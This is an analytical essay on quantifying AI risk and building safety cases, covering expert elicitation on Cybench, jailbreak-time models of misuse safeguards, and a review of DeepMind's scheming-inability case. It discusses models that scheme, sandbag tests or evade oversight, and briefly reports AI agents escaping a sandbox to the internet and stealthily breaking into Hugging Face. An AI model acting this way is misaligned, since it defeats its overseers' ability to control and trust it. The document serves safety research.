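Someone has to estimate how much a given benchmark score raises the chance of completing a step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts to do this for one step, in which a criminal group already inside a large company's network creates and installs malware.

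The experts received a baseline estimate from professional forecasters, who had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. They also received five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it with other experts, and two and a half to revise it. The researchers averaged the final estimates and did not ask for a consensus.

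They concluded that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mostly because the two discussion groups disagreed.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | Final estimates, group A | Final estimates, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
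| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the test puzzles were too self-contained, because real malware has to cope with many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of an AI model. Both groups had the same information about the model's abilities, but they disagreed about external validity, or how useful those abilities would be outside the test.

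Only five people gave an estimate for the hardest task. Their average is 58%, but none of their estimates was close to that. In the invented ransomware example, using group B's 38% for the malware step gives $97 million of added harm, just within the limit. Using group A's lowest estimate, 70%, gives $212 million, even though the AI model's benchmark score is the same.

The discussions may have created some of this split. Everyone's final estimates for the easiest task were within five points of each other, and the estimates diverged afterwards, while each group heard only its own members. One person in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Mixing the groups between tasks would have shown whether the experts really disagreed this much.

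### Nine scenarios and simulated experts

SaferAI then extended the method from one step to whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The team estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success. The inputs were records of past attacks, reviewed by specialists, and results on Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of yearly losses in dollars.

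This takes a lot of expert time. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and had one human expert look for implausible values.

The AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a statistical artifact. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, which raise the average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges without them. An estimate of harm can therefore fall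 because the experts are more confident, even if they don't think attacks have become much less dangerous.

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the small-company scenario. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 11 times too low. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore also be too low.

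The human experts also disagreed with one another, again far more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, so their totals leave out the effect of safeguards.

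### From safeguard tests to expected harm

The top claim in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces the work and explains its purpose, which is to help developers judge what safeguard test result is good enough for a given level of risk.

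The central idea is that safeguards cost attackers time, and that most people will invest only so much time in an attack. The calculation has three kinds of input:

- Experts estimate how many novices make a serious attempt each year (a), the damage if one succeeds (D), how long novices are willing to keep trying, and how their chance of success grows with time if they have no AI assistant.
- Capability tests show how much faster that chance grows with an unprotected assistant, and how many requests a novice would make per day.
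- A red team records how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards.

Account bans would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer tests them separately. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but each time they would have lost one, the developer adds the time that a second team needed to get around a ban. The risk is then

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how long novices persist. The safeguards delay p(t). If a novice with the unprotected assistant would have a certain chance of success after 100 requests, a novice facing the safeguards reaches the same chance only after the additional time it takes to get those 100 requests answered. The output is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the unprotected assistant's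 success curve, which must be a slip.)

In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, ten novices a year make a serious attempt. With an unprotected assistant, 100 requests spread over 20 weeks give a 10% chance of success, and 30% of novices would persist that long. That makes 10 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.3 successes a year. If getting past the safeguards adds half a week to each request, the project takes 70 weeks. Only 2% of novices would persist that long, so the expected number of successes falls to 0.02 a year. Without AI, it would be 0.01. The safeguards therefore cut the added risk from 0.29 successes a year to 0.01. But if 6% of novices would persist for 70 weeks, the added risk is 0.05, five times as high. The red team can measure the half week per request but not how patient attackers are.

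Universal jailbreaks matter so much in this model because an attacker can reuse one for every request. UK testers needed about seven hours to break one system's biological safeguards. If an attacker could do the same and keep using the method, a 20-week project would take about a day longer. The safeguards would slow the attacker significantly only if the developer kept blocking the method or closing accounts, or if novices took far longer than experts to find a jailbreak.

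Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep working after release, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of a warning. In their simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was soon enough. That result depends on attacks taking a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave open what a developer should do about harm that someone could cause within days.

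Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer and did not survey any experts, so we don't know how far experts would disagree about the inputs. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", accept that some of its assumptions are false, and suggest choosing values that err towards overstating the risk. If five inputs are multiplied together and each is set at twice its true value, the estimate is 32 times too high, which could lead a developer to withhold a safe product.

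The model assumes the same number of attempts per year with and without the assistant. This errs in the other direction, because it leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant exists. In the ransomware example, changing the number of attempts was enough to reverse the verdict. A developer could correct for this by assuming more attempts with the assistant than without it.

### Unsolved problems

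Jackson and colleagues drew up their list of open problems after a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the list's authors, including Murray, also developed the SaferAI method, so many of the problems are weaknesses that the method's supporters acknowledge.

One of these problems arose in the Cybench pilot, where the evaluations didn't measure the quantities that risk models need. Evaluators design tests to be repeatable and comparable, while a risk model needs an estimate of how an ability affects a real attack against people who fight back. Experts fill the gap with judgement. Jackson and colleagues want benchmarks built for particular scenarios, and they suggest using uplift studies to check individual steps. A trial like the one with 153 novices in a biology laboratory could check one estimate in this way, but it wouldn't establish the total risk.

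Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose experts think an AI model is equally likely to give attackers a 90% or a 10% chance of success at each of four steps. The average chance per step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6% chance of completing all four steps. But if the AI model gives attackers either a 90% chance at every step or a 10% chance at every step, the average chance of completing all four is about 33%, more than five times as high. Modelling these dependencies is laborious because ten inputs have 45 possible pairs.

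Incomplete coverage of scenarios may be the most serious problem for a safety case. Nobody can model every route to harm, so the total risk across the chosen scenarios is probably a lower bound on the actual risk. A lower bound can be enough to show that a risk is too high, but showing that it is acceptable also requires a separate argument that the omitted scenarios add little.

There are no past AI catastrophes to check the predictions against, and small changes in uncertain inputs can reverse a conclusion. Attackers and defenders adapt while the risk model stays the same. Replacing scarce human experts with language models is circular, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated. The workshop did not settle who should build and check risk models, though participants warned against letting one organisation advise a developer and later audit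 it.

### Numbers or words

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues for estimating risk in numbers. Numerical estimates let a regulator set a limit, as aviation regulators do, and they reveal where experts disagree. They are also easier to refute than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase risk. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the next year's losses barely change, someone can find out why.

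The argument about disagreement is the strongest of these, and the Cybench pilot supports it. Both groups could have signed a statement that AI would give criminals meaningful help, even though one expected the chance of success to nearly triple and the other expected it to rise by half. Their disagreement was visible only because they gave numbers. The argument about being proved wrong is weaker for most AI risks. An extra $104 million would be about 0.02% of the central estimate for global cybercrime, far too little to notice in the yearly totals.

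Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed risk models are worth having when the data are so poor. A complicated calculation can seem accurate even though it depends on a few guesses. This is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but a weaker reason to prefer words, since a developer that writes "moderate" has made the same guesses without stating them. A range, together with the input that would change the decision, conveys more than a single figure or a word. Developers could also sort risks into bands that each cover about a factor of ten, which implies less precision but still shows large differences.

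Rough numbers are more reliable for comparing the risks of two AI models than for estimating the absolute risk of either. If both models face the same attackers and the same victims, the harm per attack cancels out of the ratio between their risks, and so does any error in it. A developer could know that a new model poses roughly twice the risk of an old one without knowing the size of either risk. Deciding whether the doubled risk is acceptable still requires the absolute figure.

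Measure 3.4 of the Code allows qualitative estimates such as "moderate", which makes developers hard to compare. In the ransomware example, "moderate" could mean $56 million of added harm to one company and $440 million to another. Companies' own policies don't provide a common scale. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the policies of 12 developers, and all scored less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

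According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks referred to additional expected harm, while OpenAI's referred to what a model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February 2026.

Requiring numbers would not be enough to make the companies' estimates comparable, because one company could start from the $16.6 billion in reported losses and another from the $500 billion estimate, or they could model different attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a shared way of measuring and a common minimum threshold. Even without a shared way of measuring, an official who received the figures of $56 million and $440 million could trace the difference to the assumed number of attempts and ask each company to defend its assumption. If the companies reported only "moderate" and "high", the official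 could not tell whether they disagreed about the risk or just used the words differently.

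## Combining the results in one argument

A developer with test results, safeguards and a risk estimate still has to show that together they justify one conclusion. That conclusion may depend on every claim being true, or the claims may back each other up, so that one can fail as long as another holds. The strength of the argument depends on which structure the developer uses and on whether several claims could be wrong for the same reason.

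### Required claims and backup claims

Suppose the conclusion that a system is safe depends on five independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To be 90% sure of all five, the developer would need each one to be about 98% likely. The system could also be safe for reasons that nobody argued for, so the argument supports a probability of safety of at least 59%.

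Suppose a developer has two claims, each 90% likely to be true, and either is enough for the conclusion. If they are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are false, so the conclusion has 99% support. But if both come from the same kind of test and that test is flawed, they fail together. If the shared flaw is the only way they can fail, the second claim adds nothing and the support stays at 90%.

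| How the 90% claims can fail | All five required claims are true | At least one of two backup claims is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 99% |
| Mostly through one shared flaw, which has an 8% chance | 82% | 92% |
| Only through one shared flaw | 90% | 90% |

Claims that share a flaw tend to fail together. A developer who wrongly assumes they are independent will therefore be too cautious about an argument that needs every claim to hold and overconfident about one that relies on backup claims.

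### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro uses both structures. Its top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims differed from its developers' intentions. This depends on two claims, and both must be true:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing how it is deployed and overseen and being able to use that knowledge.
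- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first claim with published research and a comparison with human employees. It supported the second with behavioural tests, in which researchers gave the model artificial tasks and recorded what it did.

If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, showing that the model lacks either one is enough, so the argument still holds if one set of tests is wrong. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth, 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and 90% sure that harm requires both. If these judgements are independent, the reader can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one of the abilities, and 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, sure of the whole argument. Better tests of the model could add less than one percentage point, because they provide no evidence on whether harm requires both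 abilities.

In April 2026, six reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised the company for setting out its argument and some of its doubts unusually clearly, and for releasing its tests. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, but they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

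| Claim | Evidence DeepMind offered | What the reviewers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness | Published research, labelled as expert consensus | The research shows that awareness matters, but doesn't establish this minimum |
| People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | "Threat modelling and examples" | They found only a short analogy, with no worked examples |
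| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Five behavioural tests, with human comparisons | Moderate support for weak stealth on these tasks, weak support for weak stealth in real use |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven behavioural tests | Moderate support for these tasks, weak support for real use |

### Faults in the logic

The top claim was hard to assess because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or "internal deployment". The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for severe harm: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also didn't know whether the model would be used only within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The claim in DeepMind's diagram covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the paper's argument covered only harm through scheming.

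The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A stealthy model may not need to work out its situation if someone puts the relevant information in its prompt. A model that understands its situation but isn't stealthy might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model has neither ability, instead of arguing that it lacks at least one.

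This change would make the claim about the model's abilities harder to defend. With the same invented numbers, the chance that the model lacks both abilities is 81%, compared with 99% for the chance that it lacks at least one. But DeepMind would then have an easier claim to defend about harm, because it would need to show only that severe harm requires at least one of the abilities, rather than both. If the reviewers' objections have reduced a reader's confidence that severe harm requires both to 50%, and the reader is 80% sure that it requires at least one, the change raises support for the whole argument from about 50% to 65%.

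Even the weaker requirement is questionable. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, the agent makes a risky change to a live system, and a colleague approves it. The resulting outage could cause severe harm, even though the agent needed neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause it.

The reviewers cite two accidents against the claim about human oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Neither company was sabotaged, but both accidents show how much damage a single accepted change can do. A model that disguised sabotage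 as an ordinary mistake might need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

DeepMind also attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results supported them. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York found the same problem in a published template for AI safety cases. The template linked the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack directly to evidence.

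### Open defeaters

The reviewers' list contains 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already identified half of them. These included the risks that a model might act faster than people can oversee it, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that a model might deliberately underperform in tests. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable.

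Some defeaters contradict a claim, as the CrowdStrike accident does. The developer then has to change the claim or show that the example doesn't apply. Other defeaters weaken the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For instance, a model that may have underperformed on purpose may still lack the ability being tested, but the developer needs better evidence of that.

Developers also need to keep track of defeaters as a system changes. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each one, based on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. The record includes who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerns, why it matters, what has been done about it, what risk remains and what should prompt a new review. A card on weak oversight in the DeepMind case might name Gemini 2.5 Pro as the version and require a new review if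 the company let agents change software without human approval. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two physical systems controlled by software, but not on a frontier AI model.

### Confidence and the number of tests

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, so they counted about three distinct tests. The results are weaker evidence than eleven distinct tests would provide.

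As an invented example, suppose a model without situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time. Each independent failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks situational awareness by 1.9. Starting from even odds, a reader would be 99.9% sure that the model lacks it after 11 independent failures, but only 87% sure after three.

Even the three distinct tests are not fully independent, because they share weaknesses. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself in single sessions, whereas a deployed agent may have memory, extra tools and information from earlier work, which could give it abilities that no test in the set would reveal. A model that deliberately underperformed would also affect both the stealth and awareness results. It would need some situational awareness to recognise when underperforming would help it, so the results are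 least reliable for the models the tests are meant to detect.

DeepMind did not assess its confidence in the top claim. Its paper's summary called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram stated without qualification that the model could not cause it. The reviewers recommend that developers assess their confidence, or at least identify the weakest parts of the argument.

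They didn't calculate their own confidence figure, because a confidence assessment is of little use while an argument has logical faults and unresolved defeaters. They rated the test evidence in words, on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They thought that numbers would depend too much on individual judgement and would be hard to combine because the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who did the rating found that the process helped them think about the evidence, but they didn't find the ratings themselves useful.

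Rough numbers would still have helped a developer decide what to work on first. If it was 60% sure of the claim about human oversight and 90% sure of its test results, it would know to start with the oversight claim, even if both figures were off by ten points.

### Reusing the case in another company

Two of the reviewers and four new colleagues later tried to build on DeepMind's argument. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

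RobotCorp sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm from three months of using the agent. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one injury. The company allows half of this risk for harm involving human malice, a quarter for mistakes and a quarter for scheming. If the risk in each category stays within its share, the total stays within the limit, even if the risks are related. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the limit from anything.

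RobotCorp couldn't simply adopt DeepMind's argument. DeepMind was concerned with severe harm, which the reviewers had taken to mean losses 100 times larger than RobotCorp's limit. DeepMind had also relied on oversight within Google, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. DeepMind had presented its case as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues suggest that this reliance on oversight made it a control argument, in which a model is safe because people or other protections would stop it.

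They compiled a table of 18 defeaters, 11 of which concern the inability argument that RobotCorp inherited. One, rated high in severity, is that DeepMind's claims about stealth and situational awareness come from the same test method. As the first table in this section shows, if a flaw in that method could make both claims wrong, support for "the model lacks at least one ability" could fall from 99% to nearly 90%, however many tasks DeepMind ran.

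Another defeater is that the human comparisons were noisy, and the model did better than people on two of the five stealth tasks. DeepMind's argument depended on the model doing worse. The April reviewers also counted two of the five as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, but thought these might measure persuasion or speed more than stealth. If the two tasks do measure stealth, their results contradict the claim, and if they don't, only three tasks are left to support it.

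RobotCorp kept the inability argument for now and added two other protections. Physical limits on the robots would prevent harm even if the software were faulty, and checks on the code would catch harmful changes before the company used them. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the inability argument from any later version. They think such arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models, and cite how stealthily OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

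The two new protections could also share a flaw. RobotCorp's limit for scheming is 1 in 40,000. If the agent always tried to cause harm and the protections failed independently, each could fail once in 200 attempts and the company would still meet the limit. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that a wrong permission setting let the agent change both the robot's software and its physical limits, the risk would be at least 40 times the limit.

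RobotCorp could measure some of this dependence. Its code checks use several tools that are supposed to detect faults in different ways, and Barrett and colleagues want evidence that the tools don't all miss the same faults. The company could plant 1,000 faults and run two of the tools. If each missed 100 and they worked independently, about 10 faults would get past both. If 80 got past both, the second tool would add little protection. The agent must not have helped to build the tools, because they could then miss the same faults it does.

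By the end of their 12-week trial, Barrett and colleagues had not gathered evidence for any of the new protections. They had also changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to fund more work on the protections. The incomplete argument was enough for a funding decision because the company could fund the work without exposing anyone to the agent's code.

### The York alternative

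Feakins and colleagues would begin, as engineers in their tradition do, by listing the events that could cause harm, then record what the developer did about each one throughout the system's life. DeepMind instead began with two abilities and argued that severe harm was impossible without them, so it left out harm from a coding agent that people trust too much.

Feakins and colleagues show the alternative in their own case study. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events: the model having chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, they set out controls during development, at deployment and after release, and attach evidence to each control.

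The paper also gives an example of reducing the first risk in stages. A developer can't remove all the relevant information from a model's training data, so it trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds training that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and must also consider side effects, such as human feedback making the model more likely to flatter its users.

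Controls from different stages are more likely to fail for different reasons. For instance, removing dangerous information from training data can reduce a model's knowledge whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested. But a developer would probably check the result with a behavioural test, and might use the same test to support its claims about refusals. Controls at several stages therefore provide independent support only if the evidence for them is also independent.

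The case study is an outline that a developer would have to complete. It covers two of many possible events, so a full case would need an argument that its list of events leaves out nothing important. Its evidence comes from published studies of different models, and a technique that worked on one company's model may not work on another's. Combining the best result from each study would describe a system that nobody has built.

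### Recording what each result covers

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a way to avoid mixing evidence from different AI agent systems. It defines a deployment as a particular combination of model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, including the users. Changing any of these creates a new deployment, and evidence from the old one doesn't carry over without a separate argument.

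Each piece of evidence gets a record with the following information:

- the deployment it concerns and the requirement it tests
- what the checker could observe, such as the agent's full log or only its final result
- the kind of claim it supports, for example a guarantee, a count from a set of tests or an upper limit on a failure rate
- the result, and the tests or distribution of cases behind it
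- the assumptions it needs, and where the data and labels came from

The developer then classes each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or not addressed at all.

Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telecoms company. One rule was that the agent must not restore a phone line after seeing that the customer's contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs and the agent broke it in 30, but the benchmark marked 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome. Huang then added a gate, software that blocks the forbidden action, which would have stopped all 30 violations in the recorded runs.

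If every relevant action goes through the gate, the agent is guaranteed to follow the rule, though it still breaks the rule when run without the gate. A developer also can't combine this guarantee with the ungated agent's results on other rules, because the agent may behave differently after the gate blocks an action. Testing that would require new runs with the gate in place.

The records also help a developer avoid counting the same evidence twice. Huang trained a monitor to predict which runs would fail. It and the benchmark flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with about 93 expected if they were independent. But the monitor had learned from the benchmark's labels, and it detected none of the 30 violations of the contract rule, so Huang counts the two as one source of evidence. A similar problem affected a check of the software that looked for broken rules. A second program agreed with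 it on all 9,120 results, but both were based on the same written interpretation of the rules, so comparing them could reveal only coding errors.

Upper limits on risk are easier to combine. Suppose five requirements each have a failure rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence in each limit. The chance of failing at least one is then at most 5%, with at least 95% confidence. This holds even if the failures are related, as long as all five limits apply to the same deployment and distribution of cases.

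All the methods together flagged 407 of the 456 runs. Huang doesn't count the other 49 as safe, because the agent may have broken requirements that nobody had written down. The trial used one company's rules, an older model and simplified versions of the checking methods, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

In the DeepMind case, such a record would have shown that the tests covered the model mostly by itself, while the claim was about a model in use inside a company. DeepMind would then have had to run new tests, narrow the claim or argue that the results also applied to that use.

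### Which repairs need new experiments

DeepMind could fix several of the faults by rewriting the argument, but fixing others would require evidence it didn't have. The table combines doubts from the April review and the RobotCorp trial.

| Doubt | Better argument | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" and "internal deployment" are undefined | Define both | None |
| The top claim covers more than scheming | Narrow it, or add claims about other routes to harm | Only for any routes added |
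| One ability alone might be enough | Argue that the model lacks both | Probably, because the evidence for each is weak |
| People might not catch harmful changes | Specify who checks what | Plant harmful changes and count how many the reviewers catch |
| The tests mostly covered the model by itself | Limit the claim to the model as tested | Test the whole agent, with its tools and memory |
| Nine of the eleven awareness tests are alike | Count them as roughly one | Add tests of other parts of situational awareness |
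| The model may have underperformed on purpose | Explain why this is unlikely | Try harder to draw out its abilities, and examine its internal activity |
| Human comparisons are noisy, and two reverse | Explain what those two tasks measure | Test more people |
| Both inability claims come from one method | Stop treating them as independent | Find evidence of a different kind |

Barrett and colleagues note that employees may change how they work after using an agent for a while, in ways nobody can foresee. They think no better argument or evidence would settle this doubt beforehand. RobotCorp could still watch for such changes and restrict the agent if they appeared.

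It makes sense to repair the argument first, because the repairs determine which experiments are worth running. If DeepMind limited its claim to the model alone, it wouldn't need to test the whole agent, but the case would then be of little use to anyone deploying an agent. This order would also save reviewers time. The April team spent about four person-months on the case, and believes it could have sent the case back early with closer contact, asking for the missing definitions and risk analysis before examining the tests.

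## What regulators can require on this evidence

RobotCorp could postpone its real decision because nobody was yet exposed to the agent's code. Regulators can rarely wait, because developers release new models every few months whether or not the research is finished. Regulators can respond to incomplete evidence in five main ways: prescribe a process, limit what a developer may claim, require the developer to rule out danger, bring in outside checkers, or delay the requirement.

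### Prescribing a process

Nobody can test aircraft software for billions of hours, so aviation regulators ask how engineers built it. The main guidance, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be. At the top level, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, engineers must meet 71 objectives, and someone independent must check the work for 30 of them. For example, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that every condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers get no credit for predicted failure rates, because the committee that wrote the guidance did not trust the methods for predicting them.

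An inspector can check all of this from records, and airliners are very safe. But the process mainly shows that software meets its requirements. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function worked as specified, but the specification let a single faulty sensor trigger it repeatedly, pushing the aircraft's nose down each time. This contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Much of the aviation process has no equivalent for a language model. The model's parameters do not correspond to written requirements, and almost any prompt runs nearly all of its code, so a test that covers the code shows little about behaviour. Engineers also came to trust the aviation process over decades of flights, because they could see how often software built this way failed. There is no such record linking any way of training or testing a frontier model to a low rate of catastrophe.

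The EU's Code moved towards process requirements during drafting. Earlier drafts attached key performance indicators to the measures, and the third draft, in March 2025, dropped them. An indicator requiring 500 hours of attacks on each safeguard, for example, would have been easy to check, but 500 hours by beginners may test a safeguard less well than 50 by experts, and a figure chosen in 2025 would probably be wrong by now. The drawback of dropping the indicators is that the AI Office has to decide for each developer what "appropriate" and "state of the art" mean.

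A process requirement makes most sense when there is evidence that skipping a step causes harm. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company repaired its sandbox and resumed testing. Regulators could require developers to attack a repaired sandbox by every route they can find before using it again. This would address a failure that has already happened, though it would not prove that the sandbox is secure.

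### Limiting the claim

British nuclear regulators are very reluctant to accept a claim that a single computer-based protection system fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looks. At the Sizewell B power station, the safety case claimed no better than this rate for the computers that shut down the reactor in an emergency. The station also has a second protection system that doesn't use computers.

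The limit of one failure in 10,000 demands is close to the lowest failure rate that testing can support. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, while demonstrating one failure in 10 million would take 30 million. An operator that needs the lower rate has to add a second system that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and show that the two won't fail together.

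An AI regulator could cap the claims that behavioural tests can support. For example, it could decide that they never support a claim better than one harmful act in 1,000 opportunities, because the model might recognise the tests. RobotCorp's maximum rate of harm from scheming was 1 in 40,000. The company could then claim 1 in 1,000 from its tests and would need another protection, such as physical limits on the robots, that fails at most once in 40 times. If it couldn't show that this protection fails independently of the model's harmful acts, it would need stronger evidence for the protection alone.

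A cap is simple to apply, and it removes the incentive to make extravagant statistical claims. It also pushes developers to provide another kind of evidence, which the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found missing. But somebody has to choose the number, and the AI industry has nothing like the nuclear industry's experience to base it on. A reactor protection system has one main job, and engineers can describe most of the situations in which it must act, whereas a general-purpose model gets requests of every kind. A cap per request would also have to account for how many requests the model gets.

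Another drawback is that a developer gains nothing from evidence beyond the cap. A regulator could address this by publishing what would raise the cap, such as proof that a model behaves the same when its recognition of tests is suppressed.

### Making the developer rule out danger

Usually a model counts as dangerous only once a test shows that it is. Anthropic reversed this for biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. It took the same approach in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which treats the model as having reached the company's lower threshold, covering help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

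The biology trial with 153 novices shows how much the burden of proof matters. Its results were consistent with AI access having no effect and with it more than doubling the completion rate. If a developer sets its risk tier at a doubling, the model stays below the tier when a test has to prove that the model reaches it, but is treated as reaching the tier when the developer has to rule that out.

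The second rule also gives developers a reason to want better research, because a trial too small to find anything would leave them with expensive precautions. Under the first rule, such a trial benefits them. If 6.6% of novices succeeded with or without the AI models, a trial would need about 620 people in each group, roughly eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate.

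Reversing the burden of proof is most attractive when a precaution does much less harm than it could prevent. Suppose leaving safeguards off a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as putting them on a harmless one. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than about 1%. A filter for weapons questions may fit this description, though it also blocks some legitimate biologists. Withholding a harmless model altogether does far more harm than adding safeguards to it, so a higher chance of danger is needed to justify withholding.

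The approach is harder to apply to Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. If that doubt is justified, a regulator that required developers to rule out the higher threshold completely might never let them release a leading model. A regulator that accepted a reasonable judgement would have to define "reasonable", which is the original problem again.

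Conceding a threshold doesn't end the need for evidence either, because the developer then has to show that its safeguards work.

### Bringing in outside checkers

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The value of these audits depends on what the auditor has to attest to.

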